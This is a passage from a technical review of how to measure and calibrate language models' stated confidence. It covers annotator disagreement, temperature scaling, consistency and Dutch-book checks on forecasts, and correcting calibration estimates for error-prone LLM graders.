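The distribution error, which Baan, Aziz and colleagues call a proper scoring rule, is one only if we know the annotator shares exactly. With few annotators, it rewards exaggeration, as any absolute difference does. If 70% of people would say yes to a question and we ask five of them, the prediction with the lowest expected error is 80%. The squared difference avoids this, so it is safer for small panels.

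This hardly matters with 100 votes per item. The measures also showed something that ECE did not. The table gives RoBERTa's averages before and after temperature scaling.

| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |

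Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but little of the distribution error. It left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer on which the model matched the annotators almost exactly. Baan, Aziz and colleagues chose the temperature using the test items themselves, so a temperature fitted on separate data would probably have done no better.

Using 20 of the 100 votes on each item to predict all 100 gave far smaller errors than RoBERTa did, with or without temperature scaling. The 20 votes were among the 100, which made their errors slightly smaller, but not by enough to explain the gap.

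To apply these measures to stated confidence, we need the model to give a probability for every possible answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prompts a model to list the possible answers with a probability for each, using "None of the above" to cover the unlikely ones.

### Fitting a map to annotators' labels

If majority labels are the wrong target for measuring calibration, they are also wrong for fitting a recalibration map. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with image and text classifiers. All its results concern classifier probabilities, not stated confidence.

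Their main measure, which we can call the annotator ECE, uses individual annotators' labels. They draw one label at random from each item's annotator distribution, compute the ECE as usual, and average the results over 100 repetitions. The oracle does well on this measure because 70% of the labels drawn for a 70–30 item agree with its answer.

The annotator ECE is still an average over groups, so errors on different items can cancel, as they did for the state capitals and the citations. Tao, Luo and colleagues therefore also report Brier and log scores.

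They demonstrate the problem on artificial data with three clusters of points. Annotators always agree on the points in the two outer clusters but split 70–30 on those in the middle one. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then fitted temperature scaling to majority labels too. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the annotator ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%. Platt scaling and histogram binning gave almost the same result. If the clusters are of equal size, a network that is certain of every answer has an annotator ECE of about 10%, because it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on a third of the data. All three corrections brought the network's annotator ECE close to that level.

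The fitted temperature was 0.62, which makes confidence more extreme. To see why majority labels have this effect, suppose that a classifier gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, that annotators split 70–30 on every question, and that the classifier sides with the majority on 85 of them. Fitted to majority labels, the temperature is 1.27 and the corrected confidence is 85%. A random annotator agrees with the classifier less often:

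0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.64.

Fitting the temperature to annotators' labels therefore gives a value of 3.8 and a corrected confidence of 64%. Each fit is perfectly calibrated to its own target. The 64% is below 70% because it reflects both the disagreement among people and the classifier's mistakes about which side is the majority.

Tao, Luo and colleagues prove that fitting the temperature to majority labels gives a lower value than fitting it to annotators' labels whenever the classifier's confidence in the majority label is higher than the share of annotators who chose it. They show that if the classifier is about equally confident on clear and contested items, the resulting error grows with disagreement. A model that lowered its confidence on contested items would have a smaller error on them.

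This overconfidence can be consistent with the earlier results for RoBERTa. Temperature scaling on majority labels changed RoBERTa's average entropy error from −0.26 to 0.12, so its probabilities became more spread out than the annotators' votes. But a classifier can be too confident in its top answer and still have too much entropy overall, because a high temperature gives some probability to the third label, which annotators seldom choose.

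### How much annotation the fit needs

The most direct remedy is to keep the one-parameter map and replace the majority label with the annotator shares. If q_k is the corrected probability for label k, the log score for one item becomes

−Σ π_k ln q_k,

which is lowest when q equals π.

We can fit the temperature without the shares by drawing one annotator's label for each item, because the expected score is the same. Single labels are noisy, but the noise averages out over the calibration set, and there is only one parameter to estimate. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with about 51 human labels each, one label per image gave a temperature of 3.17 and all the labels gave 3.18, compared with 2.03 for majority labels.

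So a dataset with one label per item, each from a randomly assigned person, is already suitable for the fit. Collecting more labels and reducing them to a majority vote makes the data worse for this purpose.

When a dataset keeps only the majority labels, Tao, Luo and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities to decide how much of the training target to shift to other labels. Let ε be the average of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the majority label. With K possible labels, the new target is 1 − ε + ε/K for the majority label and ε/K for every other label. If ε is 0.2 and there are three labels, the target is 86.7%, 6.7% and 6.7%.

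The table shows results on 3,113 ChaosNLI items, half used for fitting and half for testing. DeBERTa is a classifier of the same general type as RoBERTa. The Brier scores cover all three labels, so they can't be compared with Brier scores for a single stated confidence.

| Map and labels used to fit it | RoBERTa, annotator ECE | RoBERTa, Brier | DeBERTa, annotator ECE | DeBERTa, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
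| No correction | 27.79% | 0.650 | 35.97% | 0.743 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 10.55% | 0.537 | 11.63% | 0.549 |
| Temperature, softened majority labels | 4.16% | 0.522 | 2.65% | 0.529 |
| Temperature, annotator shares | 3.22% | 0.520 | 3.45% | 0.529 |
| Temperature, one annotation per item | 2.82% | 0.519 | 3.20% | 0.529 |
| Isotonic regression, annotator shares | 2.65% | 0.549 | 2.15% | 0.554 |

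Changing the labels helped far more than changing the map. A more flexible map with 12 parameters, fitted to majority labels, had an annotator ECE of 11.55% for RoBERTa, slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling. The last four rows differ too little to rank, since results for ordinary temperature scaling varied by about half a percentage point between random splits of the data.

Isotonic regression had the lowest annotator ECE for both classifiers, but its Brier scores were worse than those of temperature scaling on majority labels. It corrects only the probability of the top label, so its probabilities for the other two labels were probably poor estimates. This would matter less for stated confidence, which is usually one number.

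Softened labels are the least reliable option because they rely on the classifier's doubt being about as large as the annotators' disagreement. On one set of skin images, this method gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 from annotator shares, and reduced annotator ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The annotators were simulated from how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another.

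The one-annotation method should also work for stated confidence. For each calibration question, we would pick one annotator at random, set y to 1 if that person gave the same answer as the model, and fit a Platt map as usual. A monotone map would still correct an 80% the same way whether it reflects a contested question or missing knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggests that separating the two is worthwhile. Knowing which inputs were ambiguous improved error prediction for every model and dataset in the paper, although the paper used uncertainty scores based on meaning, not stated numbers.

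### Tests on numbers that models state

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of stated numbers in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They gave language models the original annotation guidelines and asked what proportion of annotators would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a text. Their five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot replies. From each dataset they used 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

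The stated proportions were closer to the real ones than proportions from ten repeated answers in 92.5% of the comparisons on random items and 98.3% on contested items. But the comparison was not quite fair, because Ni and colleagues collected the repeated answers by asking for the most likely human label. A model that expected a 70–30 split could reasonably have given the majority label all ten times. Repeated answers were usually better at identifying the majority label.

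Some of the models were reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On contested items, they came closer to the annotators than ordinary assistants built on the same base models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer makes a model worse at representing several reasonable views. Asking ordinary assistants to reason step by step helped in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and others of its generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

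Ni and colleagues asked about annotators explicitly, but most confidence prompts ask how likely an answer is to be right. With these prompts, confidence falls only slightly on contested items. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three small commercial models on scoring decisions for an educational assessment. Claude Haiku's mean stated confidence fell from 90.9% where the human raters were unanimous to 83.3% where they were split, GPT Nano's from 82.4% to 76.9%, and Gemini Lite's from 99.4% to 98.0%. In a split panel of five raters, at most 80% can have given the same score, so Gemini Lite's 98% would be far too high as an estimate of agreement.

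*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model judged which of two stories was more like a third. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and chose 5 for most items. On those items, it agreed with very confident annotators 97.0% of the time but with unconfident annotators only about two thirds of the time, so the top rating covered both clear and doubtful cases.

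*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* tries to improve confidence by changing the model. It uses pairs of sentences, such as "John and Anna are married" and a version that specifies they are married to each other. The average difference between the model's activations on the two versions gives a direction for each of four types of ambiguity. DART, a fine-tuning method, then trains the model on questions with known answers and penalizes changes to the model's activations outside those directions.

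Before training, Llama 3.3 70B's token-based confidence had a smooth ECE of 0.543 on AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have several readings. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127, the penalty based on random directions to 0.136, and DART to 0.090. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on questions with answers, with a smaller part from the ambiguity directions.

The same work also measured stated confidence, which was far less well calibrated and generally improved less. On multiple-choice questions, DART improved Llama 3.3 70B's score on a combined measure of calibration and usefulness for MMLU but not for TruthfulQA. All the tests used fixed answer keys, so they do not show whether stated confidence matched how people split on a question.

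### A vote is not a chance of being true

Matching a model's confidence to the share of annotators who chose an answer makes sense when we want to know the annotators' views. When the question has a factual answer, a 70% vote can correspond to almost any probability that the majority is right.

Suppose that seven of ten people answer yes to a factual question with two equally likely answers, and that each person has an independent chance r of being right. The odds that yes is correct are

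(r / (1 − r))^(7 − 3).

If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the odds that yes is correct are about 5 to 1, or 84%. If each has a 70% chance, the odds are about 30 to 1, or 97%. But if the question involves a common misconception, so that each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the probability that yes is correct falls to 16%. People may also have copied the same source, in which case ten votes provide little more information than one.

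A biopsy can usually establish whether a skin lesion is malignant, although Tao, Luo and colleagues describe dermatologists' disagreement about lesions as irreducible uncertainty. In their simulation, dermatologists mistake melanoma for an ordinary mole, or the reverse, about 15% of the time. This rate reflects how hard the images are for people to read. A model should state higher confidence than the dermatologists' votes suggest if it reads the images better than they do, and lower confidence if it reads them worse.

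The right target for confidence depends on where the items came from. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six new judgements per image for parts of two datasets of digit images. In the part from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose labels come from the process of writing them, the new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of images. In the other part, a program had made each image by blending two digits, and a classifier had supplied the labels. There the new majority differed on about 33%.

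Pavlovic and colleagues treat the new labels as the better ones in both cases. This is reasonable for the blended images, because nobody wrote the digit and a label can mean little other than what readers see. For MNIST, which labels are better depends on the purpose. A post office, for example, wants to know which digit the writer intended, even if most readers would see another one.

### What confidence should mean in each case

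*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates annotation errors, such as lapses of attention, from disagreements in which each annotator's label is plausible. These disagreements have several causes, and different causes call for different kinds of confidence.

Some questions are ambiguous. Suppose that a user asks when a film came out and two films share the title. If 70% of users mean the newer film, and the model is 95% sure of its date, then that date has about a 67% chance of being what the user wanted. In general, for an ambiguous question,

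confidence = Σ P(reading) · P(answer is right | reading).

A more useful reply would name the film and state 95% confidence, or ask the user which film they mean. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a second model to identify questions on which a model's answers varied because the wording was unclear. Clarifying those questions greatly reduced the uncertainty, which is good evidence that the wording caused it, rather than missing knowledge.

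Models do not reliably signal ambiguity without such help. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often settle on one reading of a question and answer with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores are too low. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty methods which worked well on unambiguous questions did little better than chance on ambiguous ones. Both papers studied uncertainty methods in general, so they are only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

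A clear question can also have several right answers. If 100 people each name a prime number below 20 and 30 of them say 7, the confidence in 7 should be close to 100%, because 7 is a right answer. Matching the annotator distribution would give 30%. *Why Don't You Know?* found that uncertainty scores rise on such questions even when the model's answer is correct.

Calibrating to annotators makes the most sense for matters of judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive. There may be no fact beyond how people react, so confidence can mean the share of a named group who would agree with the model's answer. If the question is instead whether the comment breaks a platform's written rule, moderators are all trying to reach the same answer, and confidence should be the probability that the rule, correctly applied, gives the model's answer.

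Even for judgements, one number may not be enough to express a model's confidence. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that a model's even split between answers could mean that people are evenly divided or that the model doesn't know. They recommend using the probabilities to represent the division among people and separately estimating the chance that the model is wrong. For example, a model could state that about 70% of readers would find a comment offensive, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 60% and 80%. The 70% can be checked by surveying readers, and the 90% by measuring how often such ranges contain the true figure.

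When sources disagree about a fact, such as the date of a politician's retirement, confidence should match the probability that the answer is true. Experts' votes are evidence about whether it is true.

Annotators' mistakes should not affect the target. If 10% of annotators click at random among three labels, a label that everyone else chooses gets a 93.3% share instead of 100%. A model fitted to these shares would learn to state too little confidence on easy items. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), which asks models for their confidence in each label, notes that its reference labels come from fallible people and that its "accuracy" may really be agreement with them.

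Mistakes are hard to tell from sincere disagreement. One ChaosNLI item has the context "A man running a marathon talks to his friend" and the statement "There is a man running". All 100 new annotators called the statement correct, although at most three of the original five had done so. Something other than a difference of opinion must have affected the earlier votes.

### Which annotators, and how many

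The number of annotators needed depends on what we want to estimate. One randomly chosen annotator per item can be enough to fit a simple map if there are enough items. Tao, Luo and colleagues got stable results on CIFAR-10H with about 250 items. We can also use the same labels to measure the annotator ECE over a whole test set, because ordinary ECE computed against them estimates the same quantity, with more noise.

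Checking the confidence in a single answer takes many more people. The table shows what we would see with panels of different sizes if 70% of people would say yes.

| Annotators | Standard error of the share | Chance that the majority says no | Average distribution error of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 16% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5 points | under 0.1% | 0.04 |

With only five annotators per item, even a perfect prediction would appear to have nearly as much error as RoBERTa had after temperature scaling, which was 0.22 when measured against 100 votes per item. Results from small panels therefore need to be compared with the error that sampling alone would cause.

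Small panels cause another problem when researchers use the same votes to select contested items and to score predictions. If 90% of people would choose a label, about 7% of five-person panels would still split three to two. Ni and colleagues' contested items probably include some that looked contested only by chance, and a model that correctly predicted 90% would lose points on them. ChaosNLI avoids this by using new votes collected after the items were selected. But its items are all borderline cases, so a map fitted to them would probably lower confidence too much on ordinary ones.

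When there are few annotators, disagreement among models may help find contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators who were left out of the reference group. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable because even a perfect model would agree less often with a randomly chosen person on a contested text. But the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts, which human disagreement alone would not guarantee.

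The choice of annotators can matter more than their number. If 95% of one group and 45% of another find a comment offensive, and the groups are of equal size, the overall share is 70%, which is 25 points off for each group. Adding more annotators from the same mixture makes the 70% estimate more precise but doesn't reveal the split. Baan, Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that treating all annotators as one population is a simplification, and that shares from one population may not hold for another.

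The instructions also affect the votes. ChaosNLI's annotators read that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and that they might be disqualified if it was too low. This warning discourages careless answers, but it may also lead people to choose the answer they think others expect, which would reduce the measured disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues instead let their annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit separately, and excluded anyone who failed one of three checks with obvious answers. One person could then report that an image might be a 4 or a 9, which a forced choice of one digit would not have allowed.

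## How can calibration error be measured when answers are missing or unreliable?

Calculating the ECE or any other standard calibration measure requires correctness labels, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. Without them, the logical relations between questions or the verdicts of an imperfect grader can sometimes narrow the range of values that the ECE could take.

### What stated confidence alone can establish

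Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is the distance between 80% and its accuracy, which is 0 if it is right 80% of the time, 0.2 if it is always right and 0.8 if it is always wrong. The stated confidences are the same in all three cases, so ECE can't be calculated from them alone. Similarly, without the column of right answers, the ECE in the earlier example of 100 answers could be as low as 0 or as high as 0.88.

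Stated confidence does determine the Brier score that a model would expect if it were calibrated, which is the average of c(1 − c). An article in the Metaculus Journal proposes comparing this expected score with the actual one. For the 100 answers, the expected score is 0.0985 and the actual score is 0.2755, a clear sign of overconfidence. But the actual score requires outcomes, and a forecaster can easily manipulate the comparison. For answers with confidence c and accuracy a, the actual score exceeds the expected one by

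(c − a)(2c − 1),

which is zero at c = 50% whatever the accuracy. A forecaster who always states 50% therefore matches the expected score perfectly, as the article acknowledges.

Researchers who lack labels often use a stand-in, such as a second model's estimate of whether each answer is right. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't remove the problem, because two sets of questions can look identical when researchers have only unlabelled answers and a fixed stand-in, even if accuracy at the same confidence level differs between the sets.

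A stand-in for the true labels can rank two sets of confidence numbers in the wrong order. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, but the stand-in gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct. Measured against the stand-in, a constant confidence of 80% has no error and a constant 60% has a squared error of 0.04. But the constant 60% scores better against the true labels, with a Brier score of 0.24 compared with 0.28 for the constant 80%.

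Dey and colleagues prove that the stand-in's average error at each confidence level is what matters. Mistakes about individual answers do no harm if they cancel out among answers with the same confidence, but checking whether they do requires real labels. The proof covers any confidence score, although the experiments used likelihood-based and fixed-choice scores instead of stated numbers.

### What one known fact adds

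Sometimes people know how many answers are right without knowing which ones, for example when a test's organisers release only the total score. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so knowing only that 65 of the 100 answers were right would show that their ECE is at least 0.23. The total would also show that the ECE is at most 0.39, which would happen if all the 70%, 80% and 95% answers were right and most of the others were wrong.

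A researcher can also choose questions so that the share of true answers is known without checking any of them. If a set of statements is combined with the negation of each one, exactly half of the combined set is true, whatever the facts are. If a model states the probability that each statement in the combined set is true, and these probabilities average 60%, its ECE on that set is at least 0.1.

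An average stated confidence of 50% would not show that the model is calibrated. If half the statements are true, a model that states 90% for every false statement and 10% for every true one also averages 50%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9.

Conflicting answers to the same question give a similar bound, because at most one can be right. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had the open model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answer each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times and state its confidence in each answer. They grouped the answers by meaning and added up the confidence in the different groups. The total differed from 100% by about 505 percentage points on average. Since a total can be at most 100 points too low, many must have been far above 100%.

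If a model gives six different answers to a question and states 95% confidence in each, at least five are wrong, so its ECE on those answers is at least 0.78. Matta and colleagues compared the answers with the correct ones and did find severe miscalibration, with a root-mean-square calibration error (the square root of the calibration term in the Brier score) of 0.778.

Similarly, two models' stated confidences may differ so much that no set of outcomes could make both models calibrated. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this condition in *Calibration without Ground Truth*.

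### Ten consistency checks

Probabilities for related statements must obey the rules of probability. Consistency is an attractive test for long-range forecasts because it can be checked before the outcomes are known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated test built from ten such rules.

The study used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as negations and combinations. The forecasters were language models with different prompts. They answered each question separately, so they could not adjust one probability to fit another.

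The last two columns of the table show how strongly violations of each rule correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to make worse forecasts.

| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
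| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
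| Double conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

### The arbitrage measure

Paleka and colleagues' violation score measures how badly a set of probabilities breaks a rule. It is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a market where the forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not.

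Let a be the stated probability of a statement and b the stated probability of its negation. The trader moves these prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent, and earns

2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)) if the statement is true,

2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it is false.

The guaranteed profit is largest when these two amounts are equal. It is then

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a forecaster states 50% for a statement and 60% for its negation, the trader moves the prices to 44.9% and 55.1% and earns about 0.01 whether the statement is true or false. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the score is 0.01 or more. The measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their score is 0.057.

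### Does consistency predict accuracy?

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models in the test, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting platforms. Across the forecasters, how closely consistency tracked accuracy varied greatly by check. Paleka and colleagues mention correlations above 0.9 for some checks, but their results include only one, 0.92 for the conditional check. That value is partly luck because it is the highest of many correlations from a small group of forecasters, although the conditional check also did well on the news questions.

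General ability probably explains part of the link between consistency and Brier scores. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU exam questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks combined. The combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66, with an alternative measure of inconsistency that allows for random variation in the forecasts. Even a strong correlation would not make a consistency score an estimate of calibration error, because the Brier score also depends on discrimination.

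Correcting a forecaster's probabilities for consistency did not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system around GPT-4o-mini that wrote related questions, forecast them all, and returned the trader's corrected probability for the original question. The system became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but its consistency on other rules and its Brier score did not reliably improve.

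The example of 50% and 60% suggests one reason. The trader's profit equals the improvement in the total log score for the two statements, so the correction is certain to improve that total, but only by 0.01. If the original statement is true, its own score worsens by 0.11 while the score for the negation improves by 0.12. A system that returns only the forecast for the original statement is therefore not guaranteed to improve.

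These experiments covered a few versions of one small model. DINCO did lower the ECE. In this method, Wang and Stengel-Eskin divide a model's confidence in an answer by its total confidence in that answer and its rivals. In their preliminary study of 1,000 trivia questions, this total was higher on average when the model had answered incorrectly. That study measured confidence as the probability of the token "Yes", not as a number the model stated.

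Training on real outcomes can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions and then applied Paleka and colleagues' checks to questions that resolve by 2028. Violations fell by 15% overall, but the model became less consistent on negations.

### Tests on newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains Bruno de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution agrees with all of them. Searching for the best Dutch book therefore tests every implication of the probability rules for a given set of events, while Paleka and colleagues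 tested ten selected rules.

Andrews and Sarkar tested models on 100 stock-date pairs. For each pair, the models received the stock's last 60 daily returns and stated probabilities for 14 events, formed by combining four ranges for the next day's return. They asked each question in a separate session.

The score is the guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to 78.33%, 3.34 points less than the combined one. A trader who divides one unit equally among bets on the three events earns a third of that difference, or 0.011 units, whatever happens.

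Andrews and Sarkar show that this score is also the smallest amount by which the probabilities must be allowed to change, each up or down, to make them consistent. Since the true probabilities are consistent, at least one stated probability must be wrong by at least that much, and calculating this bound requires no outcomes. The scores are not comparable with Paleka and colleagues', because 50% for a statement and 60% for its negation would score 0.05 here.

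The average score ranged from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, the largest error among Mistral's 14 probabilities was therefore at least 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures (rank correlation 0.91). This is stronger evidence of a link than the 2024 results, though it comes from a single kind of forecast. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their Brier scores.

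The result also depends on how the questions are asked. In further tests of GPT-OSS-120B, some irrelevant notes in the prompt, such as a remark that the user felt optimistic, made the model much less consistent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs.

The method works just as well before anyone knows the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and the average scores were between 0.007 and 0.008.

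### Consistency without calibration

A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. In a less extreme case, a model states 80% for every statement in a set and 20% for every negation, but only half of the statements are true. It passes every negation check, and its probabilities across statements and negations average 50%, as they should, but its ECE is 0.3. A forecaster who states 50% for everything needs no knowledge to pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks.

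Matta and colleagues found that Qwen could pass some consistency checks despite poor calibration because its stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%. For a question that depends on two facts, confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first fact multiplied by confidence in the second, given the first. Stating close to 100% each time nearly satisfies this rule, since 1 × 1 = 1. Qwen's stated confidence deviated from the rule by only 0.060 on average, although its calibration error was 0.778. Confidence measured by agreement among repeated samples deviated by 0.257 on average but had a much lower calibration error, 0.251.

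Inconsistent probabilities can also be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives every statement a probability of 50%, but gives the negations 60% in one group and 40% in another group of the same size. Every pair breaks the negation rule. But if 40% of the statements in the first group and 60% of those in the second are true, each probability the model states matches the share of claims at that level that are true. Its ECE is zero because the errors in its 50% forecasts cancel across the two groups.

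### Correcting for a fallible grader

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that a grader accepts 20% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. The measured accuracy is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65.

In general, let a be the true accuracy, m the measured accuracy, e₀ the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and e₁ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

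m = a(1 − e₁) + (1 − a)e₀,

and solving for a gives

a = (m − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

In the example, (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.60, which recovers the true accuracy. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. That assumption fails when people disagree because no single answer exists.

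Lee and colleagues show that the grader overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below e₀ / (e₀ + e₁), which is 80% in the example, and understates it above that point. On a reliability diagram, the same grader would make a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident at 60%, where its answers appear to be right 65% of the time, and overconfident at 95%, where they appear to be right only 91% of the time.

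To correct the ECE, we apply the formula to the measured accuracy in each confidence bin before computing the gap between accuracy and confidence. The formula can also correct a recalibration map fitted to the grader's labels. This map estimates the chance that the grader accepts an answer, and the formula converts that into the chance that the answer is right.

Label errors can seriously harm calibration if nobody corrects for them. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted a text classifier's training and calibration labels. With clean labels, the classifier was overconfident by 6.6 percentage points. With a fifth of the labels corrupted at random, it was underconfident by 12.3 points. With a tenth corrupted, it was underconfident by 4.6 points, but the ECE was 6.4%, close to the 7.0% with clean labels,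 because ECE ignores the direction of the error. The experiment tested classifier probabilities rather than stated confidence, and it does not separate the effect of bad training labels from that of bad calibration labels.

The correction makes estimates less precise. Suppose the grader in the example judges 1,000 answers, and people check its verdicts on another 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate its error rates. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected accuracy has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 perfect labels. Having the grader judge more answers could not reduce the standard error below 2.8 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain. For a confidence bin with 40 answers, the standard error is about 10 points.

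*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when e₀ + e₁ is close to 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. At exactly 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts don't help distinguish them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related case in which a model judge looked for failures in an AI agent's conversations and reported none in a whole batch. A judge that cannot detect the failures would also report none, so only independent human checks can put an upper bound on the true failure rate.

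### When the error rates are uncertain

If we know only a range for each of the grader's error rates, we can calculate a range for the model's accuracy. Suppose the measured accuracy is 65%, the grader accepts between 10% and 30% of wrong answers, and it rejects at most 10% of right ones. The true accuracy is then between 50% and 69%. A model that states 60% confidence throughout could be overconfident by as much as 10 points or underconfident by as much as 9.

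The grader's error rates may depend on the stated confidence, which is a more serious problem for calibration. The answers a model is most sure of may include its most plausible mistakes, which are the hardest for a grader to detect. In the table of 100 answers, the model was right on 60% of the answers it marked 90%. If the grader accepts 40% of the wrong answers in that row, the measured accuracy is 73%. Correcting for the average rate of 20% gives 71%, which is still 11 points too high. We would need to estimate the error rates separately at each confidence level, which takes many more human labels.

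Error rates may also change from one model or task to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction on a model judge that compared 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews. The human-checked sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the correction assumes that the judge's error rates carry over to those pairs, which the paper calls "plausible but untested".

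When researchers do not know the grader's error rates, they can at least test how much their conclusions depend on the grader. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports two such tests for a study of 13 models' confidence in their self-evaluations. Mean confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct evaluations than for incorrect ones, and only 0.008 higher when the researchers kept just the items on which all three judges agreed. They also randomly flipped 10–30% of the judges' labels and concluded that judge errors did not explain their main finding.

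These tests are useful but cannot rule out every kind of grading error. Judges who all agree may all be wrong, and the items they agree on are probably easier than the rest. Random flips do not reproduce the errors of a judge that consistently accepts confident mistakes.

### Surrogate scoring rules

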